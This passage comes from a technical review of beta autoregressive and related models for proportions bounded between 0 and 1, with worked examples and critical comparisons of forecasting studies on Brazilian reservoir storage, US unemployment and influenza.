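This puts the coefficients on a different scale. For the Samuel reservoir in the Brazilian state of Rondônia, the estimate of φ_1 is 4.79. In an ordinary ARMA model this would mean explosive growth, but here the term adds at most 4.79 to the linear predictor, because y_{t−1} is at most 1. The predictor always stays within fixed limits, so it cannot grow indefinitely and push the mean ever closer to 0 or 1, as it can in a βARMA model with logit lags.

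The Samuel series gives the volume of usable water each month as a share of the maximum. Twelve of the 131 months used for fitting are zeros, when the remaining water was too low to generate power. The common alternative is to replace each zero with 0.001 and fit an ordinary βARMA model. Bayer and colleagues object that this only moves the excess of identical values from 0 to 0.001, where a continuous distribution cannot reproduce it either, and that it distorts the estimated coefficients. They compared the two approaches on 31 forecasts at each horizon:

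| Mean absolute error | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated βARMA | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| βARMA with zeros replaced | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.110 |

The inflated model was worse one month ahead and better at the longer horizons. The comparison does not show whether this was due to the point probabilities or to the different treatment of past values. In a second series, of maximum monthly humidity, only three of the 198 values equaled 1, and the two models' errors differed by less than 4% at every horizon reported.

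The model also restricts how the probability of a zero can vary. The estimate of π_0 for Samuel is 0.208, so the chance of a zero cannot exceed 21%, even in a severe drought, yet it is still 10% when the expected level is one half. Letting π_0 depend on the season or on the previous value would be more realistic, but it would require more parameters, and a series often has too few boundary values to estimate even one parameter well. In simulations based on the humidity series, with 300 observations, the nominal 95% confidence interval for π_1 contained the true value only 87% of the time.

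### Seasons that change

Sine and cosine terms repeat the same seasonal pattern every year. The seasonal βARMA model, or βSARMA, by Bayer and colleagues instead predicts each month partly from the same month a year earlier. With one ordinary and one seasonal autoregressive term, the formula for monthly data is

g(μ_t) = α + φ_1 g(y_{t−1}) + Φ_1 g(y_{t−12}) − φ_1Φ_1 g(y_{t−13})

The last term is easier to understand after regrouping:

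g(μ_t) = α + Φ_1 g(y_{t−12}) + φ_1[g(y_{t−1}) − Φ_1 g(y_{t−13})]

The forecast starts from last year's value for the same month. It then adjusts for how last month compared with what its own value a year earlier would have suggested. Take α = 0.2, φ_1 = 0.5 and Φ_1 = 0.6, and suppose that humidity was 0.80 in this month last year, 0.75 in the month before that and 0.70 last month. The linear predictor is

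0.2 + 0.6 × 1.386 + 0.5 × (0.847 − 0.6 × 1.099) = 1.126

and the mean is 0.755. If last month's humidity had been 0.60, the mean would have been 0.712.

This lets the seasonal pattern change from year to year, but the pattern fades as the forecasts extend further ahead. With Φ_1 = 0.6, only 22% of the seasonal swing in the logit remains three years ahead, while sine and cosine terms would keep all of it. The seasonal lags also use up data. The model above needs 13 initial values, and one with two ordinary and two seasonal autoregressive terms needs 26, which is 43% of a five-year monthly series.

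### Dependence that fades slowly

In a stationary ARMA model, the effect of a shock eventually fades at a geometric rate. Some series have long memory, which means that the effect fades much more slowly. The βARFIMA model by Pumi and colleagues allows for this by including all past errors:

g(μ_t) = α + φ_1 g(y_{t−1}) + … + c_1 r_{t−1} + c_2 r_{t−2} + c_3 r_{t−3} + …

The sum has no end, but one new parameter, d, determines all the weights together with any θ's. Without θ's, the weights are

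c_k = d × (1 + d)/2 × (2 + d)/3 × … × (k − 1 + d)/k

Pumi and colleagues restrict d to values between −0.5 and 0.5. At d = 0 all the weights vanish, leaving a βARMA model, and positive values give long memory. The difference from an autoregression appears after about a year of monthly data:

| Months since the shock | Share left in the logit, φ_1 = 0.8 and d = 0 | Share left in the logit, φ_1 = 0 and d = 0.4 |
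|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.000002 | 0.04 |

Software has to cut the sum off at the start of the data, which discards weights that are still far from zero. The link-scale errors r_t also do not average exactly zero. When d is positive, the sum of the weights grows without limit, so the effect of these errors keeps growing and a constant intercept cannot offset it. With the stored-energy precision of 11.76 and a mean of 0.70, r_t averages 0.09. For d = 0.4, the first 200 weights sum to 8.4, which adds about 0.76 to the predictor, and the first 2,000 sum to 22.6, which would add about 2.0. In a series as precise as US unemployment, the effect is small, about −0.03 after 200 months. Subtracting each error's expected value, which the digamma formula gives exactly, would remove this source of drift.

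### Precision that changes over time

With constant precision, the variance has to be proportional to μ_t(1 − μ_t), which Scher found to be wrong for stored energy. Scher, Cribari-Neto and Bayer (2024), in *Generalized βARMA model for double bounded time series forecasting*, add a second equation:

ν_t = γ + δ y_{t−1}(1 − y_{t−1})

The product y(1 − y) is largest at one half. If δ is negative, the precision is therefore lowest after a value in the middle of the range and highest after a value near a bound. For the 245 months of South Brazilian stored energy up to late 2020, Scher estimated γ = 19.68 and δ = −38.94, against a constant precision of 10.88 in the standard model. These estimates imply the following one-step standard deviations when the last value and the new mean are equal:

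| Last value and mean | Precision ν_t | Standard deviation | With constant precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.9 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| 0.80 | 13.5 | 0.105 | 0.116 |
| 0.95 | 17.8 | 0.050 | 0.063 |

A likelihood ratio test rejected constant precision (p = 0.0015), at the cost of only one extra parameter.

Scher then compared the two models' forecasts from 41 origins spaced five months apart. One month ahead, the generalized model had the smaller error in 32 of the 41 cases. If the two models were equally good and the cases independent, the probability of a result this lopsided would be well below 1 in 1,000. The generalized model had the smaller average error in 76% of cases over the first two months and in 73% over the first three. Its error averaged 83% of the standard model's at one month and 97% over six months.

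Those percentages need some care because an average of ratios gives great weight to cases in which both errors were tiny. At the last origin, the one-month error fell from 0.0167 to 0.0062, which is a 62% reduction but only about one percentage point of capacity in a single month. The count of 32 out of 41 is better evidence.

Adding a formula for the precision improves point forecasts, even though the formula for the mean stays the same, because it changes how much each observation counts in estimation. Months when the reservoirs are nearly full count for more because their estimated noise is lower. In the fits to 208 months, φ_1 rose from 0.49 to 0.58 and θ_1 from 0.26 to 0.31, so the forecasts follow the latest observation more closely. Changing precision should matter even more for prediction intervals, but Scher compared only point forecasts. In the 2024 article, Scher and colleagues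 add a second series, the useful volume of a reservoir in the same region, and again report that forecasts were typically more accurate with changing precision.

### Bounds that move

A wind farm's upper bound can fall without the forecaster knowing by how much, for instance when the grid operator orders it to produce less. In *On tracking varying bounds when forecasting bounded time series*, Pierrot and Pinson estimate this bound, b, together with the other parameters. They divide each observation x_t by b and use the generalized logit

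z_t = log[(x_t/b)^s/(1 − (x_t/b)^s)]

where s controls the shape. The transformed values z_t then follow a Gaussian autoregression.

When a past observation x_j is above the current estimate of the upper bound b, Pierrot and Pinson replace its zero probability with 1/(1 + exp(x_j − b)), which keeps the log-likelihood finite. For example, an observation 0.1 above the estimated bound adds log(0.475), or −0.74, to the log-likelihood. After each new observation, their best algorithm moves all the parameters a fixed distance in the direction that most improves the recent likelihood. The fixed distance matters because this likelihood is nearly flat in some regions and extremely steep in others.

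The moving-bound algorithms were tested on 22,029 ten-minute-ahead forecasts for the Anholt wind farm, using the continuous ranked probability score. This score measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the outcome, and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. The best moving-bound algorithm scored 0.89% of capacity, compared with 1.08% for a model with the bound fixed at 1 and 1.35% for a forecast based on the last value and recent errors.

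Most of that improvement may not come from the moving bound. The fixed-bound model used a different estimation algorithm, and that same algorithm scored 1.06% with a moving bound, only 2% better than with a fixed one. Pierrot and Pinson did not report a fixed-bound version of their best algorithm, so its advantage could come mainly from faster adaptation of the other parameters. The best algorithm's forecast distributions were also generally too narrow. When engineers have measured a reservoir's capacity, estimating the bound would only add noise.

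### Several shares that sum to one

The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to several positive shares that sum to one. If the shares have means μ_1, …, μ_J and common precision ν, the density is proportional to

y_1^(νμ_1−1) × y_2^(νμ_2−1) × … × y_J^(νμ_J−1)

In a Dirichlet ARMA model, each share on its own is beta distributed with mean μ_j and precision ν. The model applies an ARMA formula to the logarithm of each share's ratio to a reference share. With two shares, this log-ratio is the logit, and the model reduces to βARMA.

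Suppose the formula predicts log-ratios of 0.55 for employment and −2.10 for unemployment, both relative to the share of people outside the labor force. Their exponentials are 1.733 and 0.122. Dividing these and 1 by their total, 2.856, gives shares of 0.607 for employment, 0.043 for unemployment and 0.350 for people outside the labor force.

The autoregressive coefficients now form a matrix, so past values of one share can affect another. Four shares give three log-ratios, and therefore nine coefficients for every lag. The Dirichlet distribution is restrictive because, given the past, the covariance between two shares is −μ_iμ_j/(1 + ν), which is always negative. Two energy sources whose shares both rise unexpectedly in windy, rainy weather would not fit this pattern. A Gaussian model for the log-ratios, such as Brunsdon and Smith's, can have any covariance matrix.

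*Forecasting the Evolving Composition of Inbound Tourism Demand* (2026) traces the Dirichlet ARMA model to work by Zheng and Chen in 2017 and its Bayesian version to 2024. The Bayesian version gives a full predictive distribution for future shares. Analysts often summarize this distribution by its mean or median, according to *Sensitivity Analysis of Priors in the Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Moving Average Model* (2025). *A Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Conditional Heteroskedasticity Model for Forecasting Currency Shares* (2025) presents a variant for changing precision, and *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) presents one for structural breaks.

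With moving average terms, the errors again may not average zero. For a share with mean 0.1 and a reference share with mean 0.6, the average error in the log-ratio is −0.004 when ν is 1,000 but −0.40 when ν is 12. Zheng and Chen avoid this problem with a digamma-based link, as in the modified βARMA model. Katz (2025), in *Centered-Innovation MA for Bayesian Dirichlet ARMA*, keeps the simpler log-ratio link and subtracts the expected error, ψ(νμ_j) − ψ(νμ_ref) − log(μ_j/μ_ref), where "ref" marks the reference share.

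Katz compared the corrected and uncorrected models on the composition of US bank assets (cash, securities, loans and other assets) over 522 weeks. The two versions did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy across 104 one-week-ahead forecasts. The correction did help with computation when loans were the reference share. In that case, the uncorrected model produced about ten times as many divergent transitions, which are warnings that the simulation of the posterior has become unreliable. With cash as the reference, the two versions produced about the same number. These results should not be extended to low-precision series, where the correction is much larger.

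### Dependence through a Gaussian copula

Guolo and Varin's model leaves beta regression as it is and puts the time dependence elsewhere. Each y_t has a beta distribution with precision ν and a mean that depends only on covariates, such as the season:

g(μ_t) = α + βx_t

A second, unobserved series e_t follows a stationary Gaussian ARMA model with mean zero and variance one. The two parts are linked by

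y_t = F_t^(−1)(Φ(e_t))

where F_t is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution at time t, and Φ that of the standard normal. If e_t is at its 90th percentile, so is y_t. A function that joins separate distributions into a joint one in this way is called a copula, and here it is Gaussian because the e_t are jointly normal.

Suppose that the mean is 0.95 in every month and the precision is 20. The distribution function is then y^19. If this month's value is 0.98, a forecast takes three steps:

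1. Convert the value to the normal scale. Its percentile is 0.98^19 = 0.681, which corresponds to e = 0.47.
2. Forecast on that scale. If e_t is an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8, next month's value has mean 0.38 and standard deviation 0.6.
3. Convert back. The median is 0.977, and the 95% interval runs from 0.922 to 0.997.

A beta regression that ignored the past would give an interval from 0.824 to 0.999. For two months ahead, the same steps give 0.892 to 0.998. Unlike βARMA intervals, the copula model's intervals are exact at any horizon when the parameters are known, because future values of e_t remain Gaussian. Apart from changes in the covariates, the copula model is also stationary whenever the ARMA model for e_t is, so it has no runaway paths.

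The regression coefficients mean the same as in ordinary beta regression, whatever ARMA model e_t follows. They describe the expected proportion averaged over all possible pasts. In the Canadian influenza series, for example, the coefficient for the Christmas and New Year weeks compares expected illness rates in those weeks and in otherwise similar ones, so an epidemiologist can interpret it without considering the rates in previous weeks. The coefficients in a βARMA model instead describe the mean given one particular past. Because the inverse link is nonlinear, the effect on the mean averaged over all pasts is only approximately β on the logit scale.

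The dependence estimates are just as easy to interpret. If e_t = 2 in a given week, illness is at the 98th percentile for the season. The four-week correlation in this series is 0.64, so the median forecast from that week alone is e = 1.28 four weeks later, which is still the 90th percentile. The model also suits disease surveillance, which was one of its purposes. If the model is correct, the one-step forecast errors of e_t, divided by their standard deviation, are independent standard normal variables. A standard control chart can then flag a week with a standardized error above 3 as a possible outbreak. In this application, the chart would monitor Google's search-based estimates of illness, not counts of patients.

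However, the distribution of y_t given the past is no longer a beta distribution, so its mean requires numerical integration, although its median and other quantiles do not. A Gaussian copula also makes very extreme values less likely to occur together than many other copulas do, so the model could underestimate how long the worst conditions last in an epidemic or a drought. The conversion in step 1 needs a continuous distribution, so exact zeros and ones remain a problem.

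### A process whose values are exactly beta distributed

The 2013 model by Jara, Nieto-Barajas and Quintana also gives every observation a beta distribution, but uses hidden counts instead of a copula. The simplest process of this type alternates between two steps. It draws a hidden count u_t from a binomial distribution with c trials and success probability y_t, and then draws the next value from

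y_{t+1} ~ beta with shape parameters r + u_t and s + c − u_t

This is the Bayesian updating rule. If a probability has a beta distribution with shapes r and s, then after u successes in c trials its distribution is beta with shapes r + u and s + c − u. Averaging over all possible counts returns the original distribution, so if y_t is beta distributed with shapes r and s, y_{t+1} is too.

The expected next value is (r + c y_t)/(r + s + c). With r = 8.4, s = 3.6 and c = 48, this equals 0.14 + 0.8y_t. The overall mean is 0.70 and the correlation between successive values is 0.8. The forecast is a weighted average of the last value and the overall mean, so it stays inside the unit interval without a link function. It can also be computed exactly at every horizon. Jara and colleagues used several hidden counts to allow dependence over more than one lag, and applied their model to yearly unemployment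 rates.

The simple process cannot produce negative correlations. Its hidden counts also complicate estimation, which is usually done by Bayesian simulation. Covariates are also hard to include, because letting r and s change over time removes the property that motivated the model.

### Replacing the beta distribution

The quantiles of a beta distribution generally have no closed formula. Several alternatives do have one, and can therefore use the median m as a parameter in place of the mean. An ARMA formula for g(m_t) then takes the place of the one for g(μ_t). The level p is the probability of a value below the quantile:

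| Distribution | Quantile at level p | Other parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaraswamy | (1 − (1 − p)^(1/b))^(1/a), with b = log 0.5/log(1 − m^a) | a |
| Unit-Weibull | m raised to the power (log p/log 0.5)^(1/b) | b |
| Unit-log-symmetric | inverse logit of logit(m) + σQ(p) | σ |

In the last row, Q(p) is the quantile of a symmetric distribution, such as the normal. For a Kumaraswamy distribution with median 0.9 and a = 12, b is 2.09, and the formula gives a 90% interval from 0.734 to 0.978. Replacing p with a random number between 0 and 1 gives a simulated value.

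The computational benefit is small because standard software calculates beta quantiles almost instantly. Modeling the median directly is more useful, since the median is less sensitive than the mean to a long tail.

The Matsuoka distribution is simpler still, with only one parameter, p. It is the distribution of exp(−G), where G is a gamma variable with shape 3/2 and rate p. Its mean is (p/(p + 1))^1.5, so the mean also determines the variance. At a mean of 0.70, its standard deviation is 0.187, compared with a one-step standard deviation of 0.128 in the βARMA model for stored energy. At an unemployment rate of 4%, the Matsuoka standard deviation would be 0.118, nearly three times the rate itself. The model is suitable only if the data have about as much noise as the mean implies.

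*Quantile autoregressive moving average models for ratio-based bounded time series*, published in May 2026 by Saulo, Vila and Vilca, introduces the unit-log-symmetric ARMA model. With a logit link, the model is

logit(y_t) = logit(q_t) + σ(Z_t − Q(τ))

where q_t is the conditional quantile at a chosen level τ and Z_t is a symmetric random variable. With a normal Z_t and τ = 0.5, this is a logit-ARMA model. The article motivates the distribution by writing a proportion as T_1/(T_1 + T_2), the ratio of stored energy to stored energy plus free capacity. However, only log(T_1/T_2), the logit, enters the model, and any proportion can be written this way.

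The choice of τ makes no difference to the fit. Moving from the median to the 90th percentile raises every logit(q_t) by the same constant, which the intercept absorbs. In the article's simulations of purely autoregressive scenarios, the errors in the estimated φ's are identical for τ = 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Fitting the model at τ = 0.9 therefore doesn't provide a separate description of the upper tail.

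Z_t can now follow a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. For stored energy in Southeast Brazil, Saulo and colleagues chose three degrees of freedom. An unexpected change of at least 0.5 in the logit, such as a level of 0.62 when the forecast was 0.50, has a monthly probability of 1.9% under the fitted Student-t model (about once in four and a half years) and 0.18% under the normal one (about once in 45 years). When the Student-t model is estimated, an error of 0.5 gets about an eighth of the weight of a very small error, so one exceptional month has less effect on the coefficients.

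### Better distributions or lucky choices?

The article reports lower forecast errors for the Student-t model than for its competitors from three months ahead onwards. The competitors were a beta model, a Kumaraswamy model, a model based on the unit Burr XII distribution and the normal version of the new model. These are the mean squared errors of four of the five:

| Horizon | Beta | Normal logit | Student-t logit | Unit Burr XII |
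|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 |
| 3 months | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 6 months | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 |
| 10 months | 0.0039 | 0.0037 | 0.0015 | 0.0017 |

At three months, the unit Burr XII model has a lower squared error than the Student-t model, contrary to the article's text. Its percentage error is also lower (12.0% against 12.5%). The Student-t model does better from four months onwards.

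The beta and normal logit models have the same AR(2) structure and almost the same coefficients, and they gave nearly identical errors, so changing only the distribution made little difference. The Student-t model differs in structure as well as distribution, with one autoregressive and one moving average term. Its advantage at long horizons may therefore come from the dynamics instead of the heavier tails. Fitting both structures with both distributions would separate the two explanations.

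The errors also appear to come from a single forecast origin. One month ahead, the squared and percentage errors of all the models are consistent with the same outcome, about 0.24. The forecasts for later months follow smooth paths from that origin, so leading at seven horizons is closer to one success than to seven. If five models were equally good, each would have a one in five chance of coming first. Trying several distributions, orders and degrees of freedom raises the chance that at least one version of a new model does well in a given ten-month period.

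The evidence on fit is stronger. The average log-likelihood was 444.3 for the Student-t model and 410.2 for the unit Burr XII model, with similar numbers of parameters. As a rough guide, if an analyst tried 100 extensions that each added one useless parameter, the best would typically raise the log-likelihood by about 4 points, so a difference of 34 is hard to explain by that kind of search. The averages cover 99 quantile levels, but the Student-t model has the same fit at every level, so these are not 99 separate confirmations.

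Fitting the whole distribution better may not improve point forecasts much. In *Adaptive Generalized Logit-Normal Distributions for Wind Power Short-Term Forecasting*, the more flexible distribution improved point forecasts only slightly over Gaussian approaches, but its prediction intervals and full forecast distributions were substantially better than those of the other benchmarks. New distributions for proportions should therefore be compared with a logit-ARMA model that has the same lags, over many forecast origins, using a score for the whole forecast distribution.

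## Do beta models forecast better?

Few published comparisons of beta models with linear or logit models both use many forecast origins and score the whole forecast distribution. Most compare only point forecasts, and the clearest result in favor of a βARMA model comes from a single six-month period.

### One forecast of stored energy

Scher fitted five models to the stored-energy proportion in South Brazil from January 2001 to October 2016, which is 190 months, and forecast the next six months. A βARMA(1,1) model competed with two Gaussian models, a Kumaraswamy ARMA(1,1) model and Holt's exponential smoothing. Grande and colleagues later produced Bayesian forecasts for the same six months from the same data. Both studies report the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome:

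| Model | First month | First 3 months | All 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| βARMA(1,1), maximum likelihood | 0.124 | 0.136 | 0.184 |
| βARMA(1,1), Bayesian | 0.118 | 0.137 | 0.195 |
| βAR(1), Bayesian | 0.096 | 0.137 | 0.202 |
| Gaussian AR(2) | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.220 |
| Kumaraswamy ARMA(1,1) | 0.147 | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| Gaussian ARMA(1,1) | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.236 |
| Holt smoothing | 0.155 | 0.230 | 0.326 |

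Over six months, Scher's βARMA model had a 16% lower error than the AR(2) model and a 22% lower error than the Gaussian ARMA model. But all these forecasts start from October 2016, so the comparison covers only one period. From the second month on, the βARMA forecast was closer to the outcome than the AR(2) forecast, with an error about 0.04 smaller every month.

The errors also show that the model with the lowest long-run level came closest because the reservoir level had fallen and all the forecasts were too high. By the sixth month, the βARMA forecast had almost returned to its long-run level of 0.67, and the averages imply an error of 0.256 for that month alone, so the reservoirs were at either about 0.42 or about 0.93. The Gaussian ARMA forecast, which returns to roughly the sample mean of 0.71, missed by 0.313, which fits only the lower value.

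That low level was partly due to approximation error. Plug-in forecasts from this βARMA model tend to lie below the model's expected values when the reservoirs are fairly full, which happened to make them more accurate in this episode. The Bayesian βARMA model had almost the same coefficients, but Grande and colleagues drew its forecasts from the full predictive distribution. Its sixth-month error was 0.280 because its forecast was 0.024 higher than the plug-in forecast. The Kumaraswamy model's results are further evidence that the bounds were not decisive, since its forecasts also stay between 0 and 1, yet its error was practically the same as that of the Gaussian ARMA model.

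The errors depend heavily on when the forecast starts. When Scher fitted a βARMA(1,1) model to data up to October 2017, its average error over the following six months was 0.059, less than a third of the error for the forecast starting a year earlier. That difference is more than twice the gap between the best and worst ARMA-type models in the table.

### The effect of choosing different lags

The order of the model can matter as much as its distribution. In a 2023 study, Scher, Cribari-Neto and Bayer compared βARMA models chosen by the bootstrap criterion with those chosen by the Akaike, Schwarz and other standard criteria. They fitted the models to the first 75, 150 and 208 months of the stored-energy series, each time forecasting the next six months. They discarded any model whose residuals failed a portmanteau test.

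| Months of data | Bootstrap choice | Choice of the other criteria | Error, first month | Error, all 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | βAR(3) | βARMA(1,1) | 0.099 and 0.130 | 0.076 and 0.093 |
| 150 | βAR(3) | βARMA(2,1) | 0.025 and 0.032 | 0.079 and 0.079 |
| 208 | βARMA(2,3) | βARMA(1,1) | 0.006 and 0.009 | 0.059 and 0.059 |

The bootstrap choice had the lower average error in 17 of the 18 combinations of sample and horizon. These comparisons overlap heavily, because they use only three forecast origins and the six-month average includes the shorter ones. With 150 or more months of data, the choice made almost no difference over six months.

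With 75 months, though, the better order reduced the six-month error by 18%, slightly more than the βARMA model's lead over the Gaussian AR(2) in the earlier test. A comparison that changes both the lags and the distribution therefore can't show which of them improved the forecasts. This study had no linear or logit competitor, so it didn't directly test the value of the beta distribution.

### Rolling forecasts from many origins

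Grillenzoni tested linear, beta and logit autoregressions over much longer periods. For US unemployment, all three models used lags of one and six months. Starting in January 1991, Grillenzoni estimated them on a window of recent data and forecast the next one to twelve months. He then moved the window forward a month and repeated this until the end of 2019, which gives about 336 forecast origins. Window lengths ranged from 50 to 500 months.

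With a 500-month window, the three models had similar errors at every horizon, and the logit model was slightly ahead. All three did best with a 400-month window, about 33 years. A further search used the logit model with all lags up to some maximum, and a maximum of eight gave the lowest errors. Grillenzoni concluded that models with three or fewer lags were unsuitable for this series.

The stored energy test covered January 2013 to April 2018, with forecasts up to six months ahead and two lags in each model. Again the three models performed about equally. This period includes the six months in which Scher's βARMA model did so well. The comparison isn't exact, because Grillenzoni left out moving average terms and used a different error measure. Still, if beta models had a large general advantage, it should have been visible across nearly 60 forecast origins.

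These results are better evidence than a single forecast, but they have several weaknesses. Grillenzoni plots the errors but doesn't tabulate them, and calls the differences not significant without reporting a test. A test would have to allow for overlap, since twelve-month forecasts from successive months share eleven of their twelve months. The 336 forecast origins cover only about 28 separate years. Grillenzoni also chose the lags of one and six months using data up to 2019, which gave all three models some benefit of hindsight. The unemployment test stops before the jump of April 2020, so it doesn't measure how well the models forecast during such a shock.

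The error measure also affects the comparison. Grillenzoni used the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the outcome. An error of 0.10 counts as 33% when the reservoirs are at 0.30 but as 10.5% when they are at 0.95. The measure therefore gives errors the least weight in months near the upper bound, where the three models should differ most.

Percentage error also favors low forecasts. The forecast that minimizes the expected percentage error is the median of the distribution after weighting its density by 1/y. For a beta distribution, this weighting reduces the first shape parameter by one. With a mean of 0.70 and a precision of 11.76, the shape parameters change from 8.2 and 3.5 to 7.2 and 3.5, and the best forecast is about 0.68, compared with an ordinary median of 0.71. A back-transformed logit forecast is a median, which at low unemployment rates is slightly below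 the mean that a linear model forecasts. This may partly explain the logit model's small lead. Grillenzoni suggests instead that the logit reduces the inefficiency caused by changing variance.

Grillenzoni's simulations add little about forecasting, because they compare estimated coefficients. One comparison in them is also misleading. The simulated process was y_t = 0.25 + 0.5 y_{t−1} + ε_t, and the table gives the intercepts of the beta and logit models a bias of −0.249. But those intercepts are on the logit scale. The process has mean 0.5, whose logit is 0, and near that value the logit is roughly 4(y − 0.5). The equation then becomes

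z_t ≈ 0.5 z_{t−1} + 4ε_t

and the correct intercept is about 0. A reported bias of −0.2494 relative to 0.25 means that the estimates averaged 0.0006, so they were almost exactly right.

In the conclusion, Grillenzoni recommends the full beta model for stationary series with strongly asymmetric distributions. The forecasts don't directly support this advice, because the beta model didn't forecast better for stored energy, which is the more skewed and more nearly stationary of the two series.

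### Occupational deaths and rainfall

Melchior, Zanini and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Brazilian mortality rates due to occupational accidents using autoregressive moving average approaches*, compared ARIMA, βARMA and Kumaraswamy ARMA models on monthly death rates in the three states of southern Brazil from 2000 to 2017. They found that the ARIMA and βARMA models had similar accuracy in forecasts over six months and that the Kumaraswamy model was the least accurate.

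One would expect the first two to perform similarly for such rates. The upper bound is irrelevant because only a tiny share of workers die in accidents in any month. Near zero, a beta distribution is almost the same as a gamma distribution with shape μν. If this shape is 20, the standard deviation is 22% of the mean and zero is 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, so a Gaussian model is a reasonable approximation. The lower bound would matter more in a smaller population with only a few deaths a month, but a count model would be more natural there.

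*A Quantile-Based Kumaraswamy-Teissier autoregressive moving average models* (2026) compared a βARMA model only with other bounded models. It tested the βARMA model, a Kumaraswamy model and its own new model on rainfall in four zones over the twelve months of 2025. The βARMA model's mean absolute error ranged from 0.054 to 0.116. In the second zone, its error was 0.0540, compared with 0.0521 and 0.0523 for the other two models. A difference of 3% or 4% over one year could easily be due to chance.

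### Scoring the whole distribution

Point errors don't show whether a model describes its own uncertainty well. For this, forecasters use scores that compare the full forecast distribution with the outcome. The log score is

log score = −log f(y)

where f is the forecast density and y is the outcome. Lower is better. If one model's average log score is 0.10 lower than another's, its density at the outcomes was typically about 11% higher, since exp(0.10) = 1.105.

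The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Pierrot and Pinson used for their wind-power forecasts, is

CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

where Y and Y′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term measures how far the distribution lies from the outcome, and the second allows for its spread. Lower is again better. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring the CRPS: it gives credit to forecasts that put probability close to the outcome, and it is less sensitive to outliers.

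Suppose a linear model and a beta model both forecast a mean reservoir level of 0.95. The linear model has a standard deviation of 0.104, and the beta model has a precision of 20.

| Outcome | Absolute error, both models | Log score, linear | Log score, beta | CRPS, linear | CRPS, beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.02 | −1.33 | −2.40 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 3.48 | 0.192 | 0.226 |

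The absolute errors don't show which model is better. On both distribution scores, the beta model does better after the ordinary outcome and the linear model does better after the large fall. The fall affects the log score more, because that score depends on how small the density was at the observed value. A fair comparison needs enough forecasts to include such falls about as often as they really happen.

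### Influenza in the United States

In *Forecasting Flu Activity in the United States*, Lu and Meyer (2020) ran the most thorough test of a beta autoregression with such scores. They forecast the weekly percentage of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, using data from 1998 to 2018 but excluding the two pandemic seasons. They tested on the last four seasons, forecasting one to four weeks ahead from every week, which gave 836 forecasts.

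The beta model has a logit link, one or four autoregressive lags, seasonal and holiday terms, and a precision that changes with the season. It has five competitors. Two are Gaussian models for the logits, one an ARIMA model with seasonal and holiday terms and the other a seasonal ARIMA model. The third is kernel conditional density estimation (KCDE), which builds a forecast distribution from what followed similar situations in the past. The last two are Prophet, Facebook's automatic forecasting tool, and a distribution based only on the same calendar week in earlier seasons.

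| Model | Log score, all weeks | Log score, October to May | Absolute error, October to May (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, four lags | −0.12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Beta, one lag | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| KCDE | −0.12 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Logit-ARIMA | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Logit seasonal ARIMA | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Prophet | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Same week in earlier seasons | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

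The beta model with four lags beat both logit models on every measure in the table. It matched KCDE overall and took under three minutes to compute, while KCDE took more than four hours. One week ahead, the beta model had the best log score, −0.55, compared with −0.47 for logit-ARIMA and −0.42 for KCDE. KCDE did better three and four weeks ahead.

The beta distribution alone can't explain the beta model's whole lead over logit-ARIMA. The log score difference was 0.10 over all weeks but only 0.06 from October to May, which implies a difference of about 0.17 in the quiet summer weeks. Seasonal precision would produce this pattern, since the beta model can narrow its forecasts in the summer while the ARIMA model uses one variance for the whole year. The ARIMA model also differenced the logits, so its forecast intervals keep widening with the horizon. Its disadvantage grew from 0.08 one week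 ahead to 0.14 four weeks ahead. A logit model with seasonal variance and no differencing would have been a closer match to the beta model.

The number of lags also mattered. In the October to May weeks, the beta model with one lag had a worse log score than logit-ARIMA (0.43 against 0.41).

Lu and Meyer tested the differences by randomly swapping the two models' scores within pairs. The p-value for the four-lag beta model against logit-ARIMA was 0.0001 for all weeks and 0.019 for October to May. These values are probably too small, because swapping each pair separately treats the forecasts as independent, and forecasts for neighboring weeks tend to have similar errors. The data also came from only four seasons, and the study used final figures, whereas health officials have to forecast from first reports.

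The beta model's lead mostly disappeared in forecasts of the whole season. Lu and Meyer simulated 10,000 paths from each starting week to predict the size and date of the winter peak. For peak size, the four-lag beta model had a log score of 1.51, compared with 1.59 for logit-ARIMA, 1.46 for the simple historical distribution and 1.41 for KCDE. For peak date, all four models scored between 1.43 and 1.47.

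In a later article, *An endemic–epidemic beta model for time series of infectious disease proportions*, Lu and Meyer (2022) found that the beta model fitted a US flu index better than a seasonal ARIMA model for the logits. They also found that linking the regions, with weights that decline with distance, can improve regional forecasts compared with separate beta models. Neither result settles whether beta forecasts are better than logit forecasts, because the first concerns fit and the second compares beta models with one another.

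### Machine-learning competitors

Lu and Meyer left out neural networks and similar methods, citing a 2018 study in which classical statistical methods forecast better. That reason is now dated. For example, the model in *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), which combines a neural network with ARMA errors, predicted cloud cover more accurately than existing methods, including LSTM networks, which are neural networks designed for sequences. Cloud cover is a natural candidate for a beta model, but the article's conclusion doesn't mention one among the competitors.

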